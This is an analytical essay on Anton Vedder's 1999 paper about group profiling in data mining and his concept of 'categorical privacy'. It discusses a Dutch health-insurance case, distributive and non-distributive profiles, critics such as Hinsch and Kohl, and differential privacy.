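# Anton Vedder's "KDD: The Challenge to Individualism" and the idea of categorical privacy

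## What the 1999 paper argued, and the insurance case behind it

*KDD: The Challenge to Individualism* (1999) is a seven-page article by Anton Vedder in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*. It concerns a practice that computers made easy in the 1990s, in which an organisation searches a large database for patterns, attaches one to a group of people, such as the residents of a postcode, and then treats each member of the group according to it. Vedder argues that the privacy law and theory of the time fail to capture the problems this causes because they define personal data too narrowly. As a first remedy, he proposes "categorical privacy", the protection of individuals against privacy-like harm from information about their group. He then calls for moral principles other than privacy.

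Vedder is a Dutch ethicist who was a researcher at the law faculty in Tilburg in the late 1990s. According to the entry *Anton Vedder* in FRIS, the Flemish research register, Vedder has been a member of the Centre for IT & IP Law at KU Leuven in Belgium since July 2014.

### The vocabulary

Knowledge discovery in databases, or KDD, is the process of finding new and useful patterns in large data sets. Tavani (1999), in *Informational privacy, data mining, and the Internet*, describes a process in which people select, prepare and clean the data, run algorithms that look for patterns, and then interpret the results. Strictly speaking, data mining is only the search for patterns, though many writers use the term for the whole process. *Descriptive analysis and inventory of profiling practices*, a report by the European identity research network FIDIS, gives two simple examples of results. One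 is a correlation in which A occurs in 93% of the cases in which B occurs. The other is a rule that anyone who lives in postal code 12101 or earns less than €5,000 a year gets no insurance brochure.

Mining software looks for relations that nobody had thought to ask about, whereas an ordinary database query answers a specific question, such as how many widgets a company sold in Britain in 1997. Tavani illustrates this with an invented junior marketing executive, Lee, who applies to a bank for a car loan and truthfully reports earning $90,000, wanting to buy a BMW and having taken an earlier loan for a holiday in Europe. The bank mines its records and finds that executives who earn between $70,000 and $120,000, buy luxury cars and take expensive holidays often start their own business within five years. A separate search shows that most marketing entrepreneurs go bankrupt within a year of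 starting their business. The bank now regards Lee as a long-term credit risk because Lee belongs to a group that neither Lee nor the loan officers had known existed.

A group profile is a statement that ascribes one or more properties to such a group. Vedder (1998), in *Het einde van de individualiteit?* ("The end of individuality?"), compares it to a sentence with a subject and a predicate. The subject picks out people by a feature they share, such as being a breadwinner in postcode 3521 JP or working at a particular supermarket. The predicate ascribes a further property to them. In Vedder's made-up examples, the breadwinners buy more than two bottles of wine a week on average, and the supermarket staff have an increased risk of lung disease. A predicate may be true of every member or, as in both examples, only of the group as an average or a probability.

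The European Union's 1995 data protection directive defined personal data as information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person. Vedder and Naudts note in *Accountability for the Use of Algorithms in a Big Data Environment* (2017) that the General Data Protection Regulation, which replaced the directive, uses the same definition. The directive gave people rights to see the data about them, to correct errors, to learn who had received the data and to object to its processing. These rights all presuppose a record that somebody can connect with a particular person.

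### The Dutch health insurers

Vedder had worked out the problem earlier using a case from Dutch health insurance, which he describes at length in *Privatization, Information Technology and Privacy* (1997). At the time, about 60% of the Dutch population had social health insurance and the other 40% had private insurance. Under the social scheme, people paid in proportion to their income, and premiums rose to cover rising costs. To make the scheme more efficient, the government decided to gradually bring the organisations that ran it into line with private insurers. By 1997, these organisations bore part of the financial risk themselves, and about 15% of the premium no longer depended on income. They could also compete with one another and found or join private companies that sold supplementary health cover, life insurance and disability insurance.

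The social insurer and its private partner were formally separate and governed by different laws, but most employees, including the directors, worked for both, and the public saw a single organisation. The staff who wanted to sell life insurance were therefore often the same people who kept the records of a public scheme.

Those records were detailed. Some registration systems held each person's name, address, date and place of birth, sex, number and ages of children, and an indication of income. Others held the employer, or the government body that paid the person's social security. Still others held the medical care that the person had received. Privacy law barred the insurers from using this material for marketing as long as it pointed to identifiable persons. Vedder describes the way round this in one dense sentence. Unpacked, and with invented numbers, it goes roughly like this:

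1. The insurer matches its registration systems, so that a person's address, income, employer and care stand together in one record.
2. It sorts the records by a shared feature: a postcode, a street name, an employer, an income level, an age, or some combination. Say that 400 insured people live in one postcode.
3. It counts. If 40 of the 400 received sedatives, the proportion is 40/400, or 10%. The insurer can compare this figure with other postcodes, add information from outside sources, and infer how healthy the residents are likely to be.
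4. It keeps the result and drops the names. What remains is a line such as "residents of this postcode: 10% use sedatives, health prospects below average".

If the insurer sorts by employer instead of postcode, the same procedure produces a profile of a company's staff. Such a profile names nobody, but it applies to anyone who later enters that postcode or employer on an application form.

Vedder lists four uses for such profiles. An insurer could match its cover to its customers' expected medical needs and set a balanced premium. It could target its advertising, for instance by mailing an attractive offer to "the residents of this street" where health prospects were good. It could turn applicants away because of their postcode, without giving a reason. And it could sell the profiles to research institutes, other insurers, commercial medical services or employers. The only policy Dutch insurers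 had to offer everyone was a special elementary health policy, at a higher premium than normal policies, so they could refuse applicants for supplementary, life and disability insurance without explanation. As far as Vedder knew in 1997, no insurer had yet refused applicants in this way or sold its profiles.

The strongest part of the case, the refusal of healthy people because of their address, was therefore still a prediction. The chapter cites works of philosophy and business ethics but no insurers' documents or official reports, so the reader has to take Vedder's account of what the insurers were doing with their files largely on trust. The incentive is easier to accept because it follows from the reform itself. An organisation that carries financial risk, sells life insurance and holds its customers' care records has an obvious reason to use those records in its life insurance business.

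Group profiles were not new in insurance either. Vedder concedes in the 1998 article that Dutch insurers had long set some premiums by burglary and theft figures for regions of three or four provinces, and that nobody had minded. On Vedder's account, profiles had changed by 1998 because they could go down to a single numeric postcode area, cover many more kinds of information and be more accurate.

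In 1997, in a dispute about the responsibilities of companies, Vedder used the insurance case against a common view in business ethics, that firms will behave well out of self-interest because customers punish a bad reputation. Public protest can stop a company when people know what it plans to do. *Knowledge Discovery in Databases vs. Personal Privacy*, a draft article on the website KDnuggets, recounts how the software company Lotus cancelled a planned CD-ROM with data on about 100 million American households in 1990 after strong public protest. But someone who is refused insurance because of a postcode profile will usually not know that the profile exists and cannot trace the refusal to it, so the insurer has no protest to fear. Vedder concludes that the organisations must examine their own profiling and make it as transparent as they can, since nobody else has an overview of it.

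### The argument in steps

The 1999 abstract gives the central complaint, that privacy law and ethical theory "start from too narrow a definition" of personal data. The 1997 chapter and the 1998 article supply the steps that lead to it. Put together, the argument runs:

1. Organisations make group profiles at least partly from personal data.
2. After processing, the information in a profile relates to a group and no longer to an identifiable person, so it is not personal data.
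3. Organisations nevertheless use the profile to judge and treat individual members of the group. Vedder's word for this is "deindividualization": people meet with treatment based on group characteristics instead of their own characteristics and merits.
4. Privacy law, and current ethical theory about privacy, protect people only where personal data are at stake.
5. Therefore group profiles can harm individuals in ways that privacy law and theory do not cover.

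The conclusion does not depend on the claim about where profiles come from, because a profile from an impersonal source would also escape the law if insurers used it in the same way. The profiles' origin in personal data explains why the harm looks like a matter of privacy. People expect to choose whether to disclose facts about their income, children and health, and the insurer learned these facts from individuals before turning them into a statistic about a street.

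Vedder's claim about the law is better supported than his claim about theory, because the directive states its definition explicitly. Vedder admits in 1997 that philosophers mostly leave implicit the assumption that private information concerns an identifiable individual. A theorist who had never considered group profiles might be willing to drop that assumption.

The most contested point is whether a profile stays outside the definition of personal data once somebody applies it. When an insurer refuses a named applicant because of a postcode profile, it joins the profile to that applicant's file, and the combination relates to an identifiable person. Van Wel and Royakkers (2004), in *Ethical issues in web data mining*, restate Vedder's argument with approval but record in a note that not everybody agrees, because applying a profile could count as processing personal data. Vedder later moved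 towards that position, accepting in *Why data protection and transparency are not enough when facing social problems* (2018) that even a profile of averages and chances can qualify as personal data once someone applies it to a demonstrable individual. The named applicant may now have legal protection, but it probably doesn't extend to a household that never receives the offer because the mailing went to a healthier street, or to residents whose profile an insurer sells on without names.

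### Two kinds of individualism

Vedder ends the 1999 abstract by warning that, if nobody states these problems clearly, KDD may one day turn out to have undermined the "methodic and normative individualism" that pervades mainstream morality and moral theory. Methodic individualism and normative individualism do not depend on each other.

Methodic individualism concerns how to explain or analyse things. Social scientists usually call it methodological individualism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism* traces to the sociologist Max Weber. It holds that an explanation of a social phenomenon must show how it results from the actions of individuals, and must explain those actions by the intentions and beliefs behind them. A bank run, for example, happens because many depositors each fear for their savings and withdraw them. Vedder is writing about morality,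 so the phrase probably refers to a similar habit of analysing moral problems by asking which person did what to which other person.

Normative individualism holds that individual persons are what ultimately matters in morality, and that each has a claim to be judged by their own characteristics and merits. One can hold this view without accepting methodological individualism, which explains social phenomena through individual choices, and vice versa. An economist, for example, may explain every price through individual choices and still put the nation's interest above that of any citizen.

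Group profiling challenges individualism both as a method and as a norm. The FIDIS report notes that users of data mining care little about the causes of behaviour or the reasons for it, and want correlations that predict it. This is a problem for the method, because a profile of a street can forecast insurance claims without explaining why any one resident falls ill, and the harm it does is hard to describe as something one person did to another. The problem for the norm is more direct, because an insurer that acts on the forecast ignores what is true of the applicant.

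In the 1998 article, Vedder calls for a concept of privacy without its "too strict individualism" about personal data, out of respect for the identity of individual persons. If the later warning should be read the same way, Vedder would loosen individualism as a method in order to keep it as a norm.

### Earlier versions of the argument

Much of this was in print before 1999. A footnote in the 1998 article lists a 1996 piece by Vedder in a Dutch public health journal, with "(Categoriale) privacy" in its title. The 1997 chapter, in a collection on business ethics, contains the insurance case, the complaint about the definition of personal data and the proposal of "categorial" privacy, as Vedder then spelled it in English. It also contains Vedder's reasons for thinking that neither a collective right to privacy nor individual consent would solve the problem.

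The Dutch article of 1998 added the comparison with subject and predicate, and explained the difference between properties that every member has and properties of the group as a whole. In it Vedder also objected that privacy dominated the debate about information technology, and called for norms of social justice alongside it. He repeated this call in more general terms in the English article a year later. He then presented *Knowledge Discovery in Databases and De-Individualization* (1998) at a computer ethics conference at the London School of Economics on 14 and 15 December, where Tavani also presented a paper on data mining and privacy. The abstract of Vedder's paper closely matches the 1999 one, including the words "too narrow a definition", and still has the spelling "categorial".

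The 1999 abstract adds the spelling "categorical", which van Wel and Royakkers also use. It also adds an explicit warning about individualism, although the title of the 1998 article was already a question about whether individuality was ending.

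## How a group profile can misdescribe the people in it

An insurer that refuses an applicant because of a postcode profile treats a fact about the postcode as a fact about the applicant. Whether this is a mistake depends on the kind of property in the profile. In the 1998 article, Vedder distinguishes distributive from non-distributive properties.

### Distributive and non-distributive properties

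A property is distributive when every member of the group has it individually and without qualification. We can understand it as a property of each member without referring to the others, and members often keep it when they leave the group. In one of Vedder's invented profiles, the staff of a supermarket received a retention bonus of 250 guilders last year, and this remains true of an employee who later resigns.

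A property is non-distributive when it belongs to the group as an average, a probability, a proportion or a difference from other groups. It applies to individuals only as members of the group, and understanding it requires looking at several members together, and sometimes at other groups. In another of Vedder's profiles, 30- to 40-year-olds in one district of Utrecht use more sedatives than people of that age elsewhere in the city. A resident of that age who has never taken a sedative is still a full member of this group.

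Everyday wording often obscures whether a claim about a group applies to each member. Vedder's example is "the breadwinners of 3521 JP earn more than breadwinners of 3521 QZ". This is distributive if it means that each breadwinner in JP earns more than any breadwinner in QZ, but it need not be if it means that those in JP earn more taken together. Suppose each postcode has three breadwinners. Those in JP earn 30,000, 30,000 and 90,000 guilders, and those in QZ earn 40,000 each. The JP group earns more, 150,000 guilders against 120,000, but two of its three breadwinners earn less than anyone in QZ.

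Vedder adds that usually only an investigation of the actual members can settle whether a profile is distributive. In *The Pixelated Person*, Kohl doubts that the line between distributive and non-distributive profiles is sharp even then. Someone who has seen only white swans may assume that all swans are white, so a distributive profile based on observation may only seem certain. This is a fair warning about large populations, where one exception can go unnoticed, but it makes little difference to the insurance case, because nobody supposes that every resident of a postcode is ill.

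Vedder thinks existing privacy law can mostly handle distributive profiles, because whatever is true of the group is also true of each identifiable member. Problems arise when organisations use non-distributive profiles as if they were distributive.

In an invented example, a postcode has 1,000 adults, and 100 of them (10%) use sedatives. An insurer that rejects everyone in the postcode to avoid sedative users turns away 900 people for a trait they lack. The 10% figure is correct for the postcode and misdescribes people only when the insurer applies it to individual residents.

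The insurer also misses most of the people it wanted to avoid. Suppose the city has 19 other postcodes of 1,000 adults each, where 5% use sedatives, and the insurer accepts everybody there, including 950 users. Hinsch, in *Differences That Make a Difference*, broadly defends statistical profiling but counts both errors as matters of fairness. The 900 non-users in the refused postcode can object that the reason for the refusal does not apply to them. The 100 users there can object that the choice was arbitrary, since 950 people with the same trait got cover.

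Hinsch sketches an index that combines the two errors. It is the share of people with the trait whom the profile picks out, minus the share of people without the trait whom it picks out. In the invented city, that is 100/1,050, or about 9.5%, minus 900/18,950, or about 4.7%, which gives roughly 0.05. A perfect profile would score 1, and random selection would score 0. Hinsch does not equate this number with fairness, because a wrongful refusal may matter more or less than a missed case, depending on what is at stake.

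The insurer could answer that it assigned each resident a higher risk because policies in this postcode cost more on average, and that it never assumed all 1,000 residents used sedatives.

### Mary, the red Opel Corsa and the Jack Russell

In the 2018 paper, Vedder imagines that data mining finds that people who own both a red Opel Corsa and a Jack Russell terrier have a relatively high average risk of an incurable, fatal disease. If this property is non-distributive, Mary, who owns both, may no longer count as high-risk once she sells the car or gives away the dog, although nothing about her body has changed. If it were distributive, for instance because every member of the group carried a harmful gene, she would remain at high risk.

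Mary may also be the healthiest person in the world. Vedder holds that "high risk" and "excellent prospects" can then both be true of her, from different perspectives. The two are compatible because a risk estimate is a conditional probability, the chance of an outcome given certain information. Suppose 5% of people with this car and this dog develop the disease, but only 0.1% of those among them whose medical tests are clear, as Mary's are. Someone who knows only about the car and the dog should put her risk at 5%, while a doctor who has also seen the tests should put it at 0.1%.

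But this explanation also supports an objection to Vedder. Everyone belongs to many groups, and a risk estimate depends on which group, or "reference class", the assessor chooses. Vedder contrasts Mary as a group member with Mary as an individual in her own right, but the doctor's 0.1% is also a group statistic, about people with test results like hers. Hinsch argues in general terms that statistical knowledge about groups is not categorically different from knowledge about individuals, because all we know about a person is which general features they share with others and what people with those features tend to do. On Hinsch's view, the demand "don't judge me by my group" leads to "don't judge me by my past", which nobody could accept as a strict rule.

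The objection seems right about risks, because an assessor can choose only between coarser and finer groups. But the objection does not help the insurer in the sedatives example if the insurer really is refusing people for using sedatives. Whether a resident takes sedatives is a present fact about that resident, and 900 of the 1,000 do not take them, however the residents are grouped.

Even for estimating risks, some groups are better to use than others. Drawing on the philosophers Rudolf Carnap and Carl Hempel, Hinsch says an assessor should consider all the available evidence and choose the most specific group that makes a statistical difference. If borrowers in a neighbourhood often default but self-employed women there default much less often, a bank should assess a self-employed woman from that neighbourhood by the lower rate. Hinsch thinks fairness requires this as well as good statistics,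 and that nobody should act against a person on the basis of a profile if they know, or could easily find out, that it gives the wrong result for that person.

By this standard, an insurer that rejects people by postcode when it could ask a few health questions acts unfairly, even if its statistics are sound. But the remedy reduces privacy, because the insurer has to learn more about applicants to place them in a narrower group. Mary can avoid being judged by the statistics about her car only by showing someone her test results. Hinsch concedes in a note that there are limits to what an assessor may, or must, find out.

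### Bad luck, good luck and stigma

Deindividualization is broader than misdescription. As Vedder defines it in the 1999 abstract, it concerns the basis on which people judge and treat someone, so it can occur even when the judgment is correct. The 100 sedative users in the refused postcode are also treated according to their group, although the profile fits them.

The 1998 article divides the consequences into "material" and "immaterial" ones, without ranking them. Material consequences are concrete setbacks to a person's ability to prosper and take part in society. For example, an organisation may deny someone insurance, work, credit or health care, or never tell them about the offer. People who pay on time may get no loan because their group has a reputation for paying late, which Vedder calls brute bad luck. People with poor prospects who belong to a favoured group have dumb good luck.

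Vedder fears that the unlucky will far outnumber the lucky, because a closer look at the individual often follows the first selection. If everybody in the invented city applied, the 950 sedative users in the accepted postcodes would at first slightly outnumber the 900 non-users in the refused one. But if the insurer then sent a health questionnaire to the applicants it had not yet refused and identified four in five of the users, only 190 people would still be lucky. The 900 non-users would stay refused, because they would never get the questionnaire that would have cleared them.

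The argument depends on whether the insurer refuses people by postcode before questioning them. If it used the postcode only to decide whom to question more closely, the questionnaire would identify the people whom the profile misdescribes. Vedder gives no figures on how often organisations do either, so the claim is plausible for outright refusals by postcode but doubtful as a general rule.

Immaterial consequences appear more slowly, and they affect society as a whole as much as particular people. Vedder predicts that a "virtual entity", an abstraction of the group, will increasingly represent a person in dealings with others. The person will have limited say in how it represents them, and fewer chances to show what they are like. For example, a lender that looks only at a tenant's postcode will never see that the tenant has paid every bill on time for ten years.

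Stigma is the other immaterial consequence. Sensitive information about a group, such as the medical care its members have received or their contacts with the police, may become common opinion and feed existing prejudice. This can hurt people who never apply for insurance or a loan. Vedder presents no study of either effect. The prediction about stigma is easier to believe because it requires only that such information becomes public.

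The 2018 paper adds the harm of unwanted knowledge. Mary, who likes to read about epidemiology, comes across the finding in a journal and is frightened when she recognises herself in it from the dog and the car. Patient law in many countries gives people a right not to know unintended results of medical tests, and Vedder asks whether people need similar protection from the results of data mining.

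### Whether any of this is new

Vedder considers the objection that people have always generalised about groups. He grants that every generalisation has such problems to some extent, and that non-distributive profiles closely resemble stereotypes. But he replies, as he does about insurers' old regional premiums, that the scale has changed, with smaller groups, more kinds of information and greater accuracy.

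An organisation can also hide its criterion behind a trivial trait. If data mining showed that the type of car people own correlates with their health prospects, a life insurer could ask applicants what they drive, and few of them would recognise this as a question about their health.

Greater accuracy is an odd item in this list because it seems to weaken the complaint. Suppose that 80 of the 100 sedative users in the invented postcode live in two streets with 200 adults between them, and the insurer now refuses only those streets. It then refuses 120 people for a trait they lack, down from 900. If the insurer could keep improving the profile, it would end up with a group in which everybody uses sedatives. The profile would then be distributive and would misdescribe nobody.

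A more accurate profile harms fewer people only if it gets better at telling users from non-users. If the insurer counts more carefully and corrects 10% to 10.2%, it describes the postcode better but still refuses about 900 non-users. Even when a better profile reduces that number to 120, the insurer may be less willing to listen to those 120 because the profile is usually right.

Part of the complaint against group profiles applies even when the profiler makes no error. *The Epistemology of Non-distributive Profiles*, an article by the philosopher Patrick Allo, shifts the focus from mistaken classification to asymmetries of information, interest and perspective between the profiler and the person. These asymmetries put the person in a weaker position to know what they need to know. An applicant who answers the question about the car without knowing why the insurer asks it is at this disadvantage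 even if the insurer's conclusion is correct.

Hinsch is more hopeful about transparency because programmers must specify a computational profile explicitly, which in principle makes it easier to monitor than human intuition. This may well be true for an auditor with access to the system, but it does not help an applicant who sees only the question about the car.

### Treating persons as individuals

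Vedder's complaint relies on the principle that we should treat people as individuals. Many people take this principle for granted, though philosophers disagree about what it means and whether it is true.

Kohl quotes Vedder's definition of deindividualization and rejects the objection behind it. Kohl argues that profiling someone only from their own past also stereotypes them, because it treats them as if they will not change. Such profiling also requires comparison with data about many other people, without which a record of someone's social media activity could not indicate depression or creditworthiness. Kohl then takes up the defence of generalisation in Frederick Schauer's book *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes*. Travellers choose airlines by their safety records and employers prefer graduates with good grades, knowing that the rule will sometimes fail. According to Schauer,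 such rules often lead to fewer mistakes overall than case-by-case judgment, which leaves more room for inconsistency.

Kohl even finds moral virtues in the practice. Applying one criterion to everybody treats people formally as equals, and a simple criterion lets them see how someone reached a decision about them. They can also act on it, for instance by working for better grades. This last defence does not cover the practices that worry Vedder most, because an applicant who has no idea that the car counts cannot do anything about it. Kohl also defends only generalisations with a sound empirical basis, makes an exception for historically disadvantaged groups, and criticises profiling with big data for deepening inequalities of power.

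The simplest version of the principle, that it is always wrong to judge people by their group, is too strong. In *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, Beeghly (2018) imagines a five-year-old who has lost her mother in a grocery store and expects help from someone in a uniform, whom she takes for an employee. The child judges a stranger by apparent group membership and does nothing wrong. Beeghly therefore turns to two more careful versions.

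Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen proposes that we treat someone as an individual when we use all the relevant information reasonably available to us in deciding how to treat them. This is close to Hinsch's standard, and an insurer that skips a cheap health questionnaire would fail to meet it. Beeghly objects that the proposal cannot explain why failing to treat someone as an individual is a moral failure. A woman who ignores available information about a cup in her cupboard also fails to treat the cup as an individual in this sense, but she wrongs nobody.

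Benjamin Eidelson bases his version on respect for autonomy. He argues that when we judge people, we should give reasonable weight to the available evidence of how they have shaped their lives through their own choices, and we should not belittle their capacity to choose. The tenant with ten years of paid bills could appeal to this. In Beeghly's counterexample, a bigot on a passing bus silently condemns a group of gay protesters. He has no reasonable way of learning about them individually, and he may believe that they chose freely, so he can meet both of Eidelson's conditions even though his judgment is wrong. Beeghly concludes that the complaint about individuality always depends on other moral objections and covers only some cases of wrongful stereotyping.

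In a newer proposal, *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, Munch and Knudsen ask whether the evidence bears on a person's agency, meaning what the person does because of their own beliefs, desires and intentions. A father in an emergency room who grabs the first person in a white coat relies on a sensible generalisation, because being a doctor explains both the coat and the ability to help a sick child. When an admissions officer rejects an applicant because the name suggests a racial group with a higher crime rate, no such explanation links the name to how this applicant will act. Munch and Knudsen also mention groups based on a random feature, such as shoe size, which makes no difference to how the members act. The owners of red Corsas and Jack Russells seem to be such a group.

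This account fits Vedder's complaint well for credit and work. Whether somebody repays a loan depends partly on what they decide to do, and a neighbour's late payments are poor evidence of that decision. The account supports the complaint much less for health insurance, because falling ill is mostly not something a person does. Munch and Knudsen also think the failure is essentially one of reasoning from unsuitable evidence, and that it becomes a moral wrong only when something else, such as unfairness, accompanies it. A healthy resident who cannot get life insurance because of their postcode therefore has a better complaint about the unfair distribution of insurance than about disrespect for individuality.

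## Categorical privacy and the limits of individual data rights

Even so, Vedder at first described that resident's complaint as one about privacy. Existing ideas of privacy did not fit it, so in the 1997 chapter he proposed a new one "for the time being".

### The two conditions

Under the 1997 definition, categorical privacy concerns information that meets two conditions:

1. It originally came from the personal sphere of individuals, but after aggregation and statistical processing it carries identifiers of a group and no longer those of individual persons.
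2. When someone attaches it to the group and discloses it, it is apt to harm the group's members in the same way as it would harm an individual if it carried that individual's identifiers.

The line "residents of this postcode: 10% use sedatives" meets the first condition because the insurer compiled it from care records. It meets the second because an insurer may refuse an applicant after reading it, just as the insurer may after reading "this applicant uses sedatives" in a personal file.

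Under the first condition, the origin of the information matters. Suppose an insurer buys air quality measurements, finds that one postcode has dirty air, and refuses life insurance to everyone there. The residents suffer the same refusal, but the insurer took nothing from their personal sphere, so it has not infringed their categorical privacy. Vedder seems to have dropped this restriction later, writing in the 2018 paper that the data going into and coming out of machine learning need not be about human beings to affect people in questionable ways.

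Vedder defines the personal sphere by convention, relying on what a society already treats as private, such as income and health. This works for care records but less well for the practice Mühlhoff (2022) describes in *Predictive Privacy*, in which a company compares one person's usage or tracking data with the possibly anonymous data of many others to predict that person's sexual orientation or the course of an illness. Few people would count their clicks as part of their personal sphere, although the predictions drawn from them are clearly about it.

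The 1998 article defines categorical privacy more loosely. It is at stake when information about a "relatively easily identifiable" group brings its members the typical drawbacks of a privacy infringement. Vedder adds that he is not particularly attached to the term. He thinks it more important to agree that privacy also covers information that an organisation draws from personal data, processes until it no longer counts as personal data, and then applies to individuals as if it still did. This wording is easier to use than the 1997 definition because it depends on what the organisation does with the information and requires no comparison of harms. The requirement that the group be easily identifiable works for postcodes, but it would exclude the owners of red Corsas and Jack Russells, whom hardly anyone would recognise as a group.

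### Why the right does not belong to the group

The 1998 article describes individual privacy in the usual sense as a person's ability to control the disclosure and spread of data about their personal sphere. Categorical privacy also protects the individual, and Vedder bases it on the same values: autonomy in how people present themselves, individuality, and certain social interests. It differs only in that the information refers to a group.

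Vedder (1997) rejects the alternative of giving the group itself a right to privacy. He says that defenders of collective rights usually treat a group as something like a moral person, or at least as having a character that does not reduce to its members. They also assume that it is organised enough to exercise its rights itself or through a representative. A trade union fits this description, since its members know they belong to it and its board can hire a lawyer. But the people in a postcode profile mostly don't know they form a group. The profiler drew its boundaries, and the members owe each other no particular loyalty and have no way to make decisions together.

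This is not enough to justify Vedder's choice. An infant cannot go to court either, but a guardian can exercise the infant's rights, and a public authority could do the same for the residents of a postcode. A better reason for his choice is that the harm falls on individuals. If the insurer wrongs anybody by using the profile, it wrongs the 900 non-users it refuses and perhaps the 100 users, but it does no further harm to the postcode. It is less clear that an ethnic or religious community suffers no separate harm, and later theorists of group privacy disagree about this.

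### A privacy harm or an unfair decision?

The second condition requires the "same kind of negative consequences" as a disclosure about an individual would have. But an applicant can lose insurance without any invasion of privacy, for example when an insurer openly asks about sedatives, gets an honest answer and refuses cover. A postcode profile that leads insurers to refuse people can therefore meet the second condition because of a consequence that has no special connection with privacy.

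The profile also reveals very little about any one resident. In the invented city, 1,050 of the 20,000 adults (5.25%) use sedatives. An insurer that learns that the rate in one postcode is 10% raises its estimate for each resident there by less than five percentage points. This slightly exposes a true fact about the residents who use sedatives, but those who don't had no such secret to expose, and the harm to them comes from the decision the insurer bases on the figure.

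Vedder considered describing the problem as unfairness. In 1997 he granted that the ideal of fair equality of opportunity captures some of it, but he observed that people mostly invoke this ideal against selection by unchosen traits, such as skin colour or sex, whereas the residents may not have the trait in the profile at all. This is a weak reason to look for another description, because refusing people for a trait they lack can hardly be less unfair than refusing them for one they cannot help.

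Vedder's other reason is better. Some people will feel that something is wrong with making the profile, even before anyone uses it to refuse somebody, because it consists of facts that individuals are normally free to keep to themselves. Unfair selection cannot explain that feeling. Privacy also fits the slower effects that Vedder calls immaterial. If neighbours learn that many people in a street take sedatives and begin to look at the residents differently, the residents lose some control over how others see them. In 1998 Vedder applies his wider idea of privacy mainly to these effects, and judges the refusals by norms of social justice. Read this way, the second condition does describe a privacy harm, but it no longer covers the insurance case that led him to write it.

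Legal scholars still disagree about how broadly to define privacy. Angel and Calo (2024), in *Distinguishing Privacy Law*, complain that their field gave up on defining privacy and now studies whatever courts or scholars call by that name, from consumer manipulation to algorithmic bias. Solove, whose taxonomy of privacy problems they criticise, replies that privacy is many different things with family resemblances. Solove (2026), in *Against Privacy Essentialism*, also points out that what a conception of privacy leaves out often affects whether the law protects it at all. That is a good practical reason for a broad definition. In the case of the refusals, though, a broad definition directs people towards the usual remedies of privacy law, which work badly against a group profile.

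### Why consent and opting out fail

Consent normally settles a question of privacy. For example, if a patient agrees to let a hospital share their file, the hospital does not wrong them by sharing it. Vedder argues that consent cannot work this way for group profiles, because the group is rarely organised enough to make a collective decision and one member's refusal does not stop the profile.

The postcode has 1,000 adults, of whom 100 use sedatives. If 100 people withdraw their records, the insurer counts the other 900.

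| Who withdraws | Users left in the data | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 of 1,000 | 10% |
| 100 people, none of them users | 100 of 900 | 11.1% |
| 100 people, 50 of them users | 50 of 900 | 5.6% |

The true rate is 10% in every case, and the insurer judges all 1,000 residents by its estimate, including the 100 who withdrew. In the second case, healthy people who care about their privacy have made their own postcode look worse. Vedder has this kind of effect in mind when he says a refusal can harm other members of the group as well as the person who refuses. He overlooks the third case, in which the error helps all the residents. At 5.6%, the postcode looks much like the rest of the city, where the rate is 5%, and the insurer might accept everyone in the postcode.

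If people withdraw at random, very little changes. About 10 of the 100 who withdraw would be users, leaving 90 users among the remaining 900, or 10% again. Vedder wrote in 1998 that an individual is fairly powerless as long as a majority of the group does not turn against profiling. Even a majority may not be enough. If 900 of the 1,000 withdrew at random, the remaining 100 records would still typically give an estimate within about three percentage points of the true rate. An insurer with no records from the postcode could estimate the postcode's rate from similar ones elsewhere. Economists call the effects of one person's disclosure on others data externalities. Kasy argues in *Individual property rights or collective democratic governance* that these externalities make protecting individual privacy a different policy from governing data collectively.

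The other individual rights don't help either. A resident can inspect their own record and correct a mistake in it, but the postcode's rate won't change. They also can't demand a correction of the rate, because it is accurate.

### Differential privacy and the smoker

When one person leaves the data, the estimate moves from 10% to 10.01% if that person is a non-user and to 9.91% if they are a user. Computer scientists have turned this kind of insensitivity to a single person into a definition of privacy, called differential privacy. A procedure M that publishes results from a database is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for any set S of possible results,

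Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee. At ε = 0.1, adding or removing one person's record can raise the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.105. At ε = 10, that limit is about 22,000, which guarantees almost nothing. *Enforcing Demographic Coherence* (Bun, Carmosino and colleagues, 2025) cites an industry survey that found values from 0.1 to more than 10.

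To meet the definition, an organisation usually adds random noise to its results. If the insurer counted the sedative users in the postcode and added standard noise for ε = 0.1, its count would be off by about ten people on average, so the rate in its profile would usually be between about 9% and 11%. The noise hides whether any given resident is in the data, but it hardly affects the comparison with the 5% found elsewhere, so the insurer can still refuse the whole postcode.

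The inventors of differential privacy intended this result. Cynthia Dwork and Aaron Roth explain it in their 2014 textbook, *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, with the example of a medical study that finds that smoking causes cancer. An insurer that knows somebody smokes may raise that person's premium because of the study. The study has harmed the smoker, but it would have reached the same conclusion if the smoker had not taken part, so Dwork and Roth do not count the harm as a breach of privacy. Differential privacy protects people from the consequences of taking part in a study, but not from what others can learn about people like them.

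Under Vedder's definition, the same finding is a matter of categorical privacy, because the study took information from individuals' personal sphere and attached a risk to a group, smokers, whose members are then worse off for it. The example is partly a problem for him, since the finding is also valuable to smokers, who may decide to quit. A definition of privacy that makes the finding objectionable needs some further principle to separate useful epidemiology from refusing people because of their postcode. But the example also shows that the mathematical definition does not answer Vedder, because that definition assumes that a privacy harm must come from one's own participation, which he denies.

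Demographic coherence, the condition that Bun and colleagues propose, at first looks closer to Vedder's concern. It begins with the harm that predictions do to people, whether or not anyone meant to attack their privacy, and it does not require the predictions to be true. The test works as follows:

1. Split a dataset at random into two halves.
2. Publish something based on the first half only, and let somebody build a predictor from what was published. The predictor gives each person a score between −1 and 1, for instance for how likely they are to have a disability.
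3. Compare the scores of the people in the first half with those of the people in the second.

The two halves differ only by chance, so a large difference in scores means that being in the published data changed how the predictor scores people. The published data pass if, however the predictor is built, the distance between the two sets of scores has a probability of at most β of reaching a chosen limit α. The full definition also applies the test within subgroups, so that harm to a small group is not hidden in the average. In one experiment, Bun and colleagues removed names and locations from real data but kept other attributes, including cognitive disability. A predictor built from the remaining data was substantially more likely to identify people with a cognitive disability if their own records were included. Taking part could therefore expose them to discrimination by an employer who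 used the predictor.

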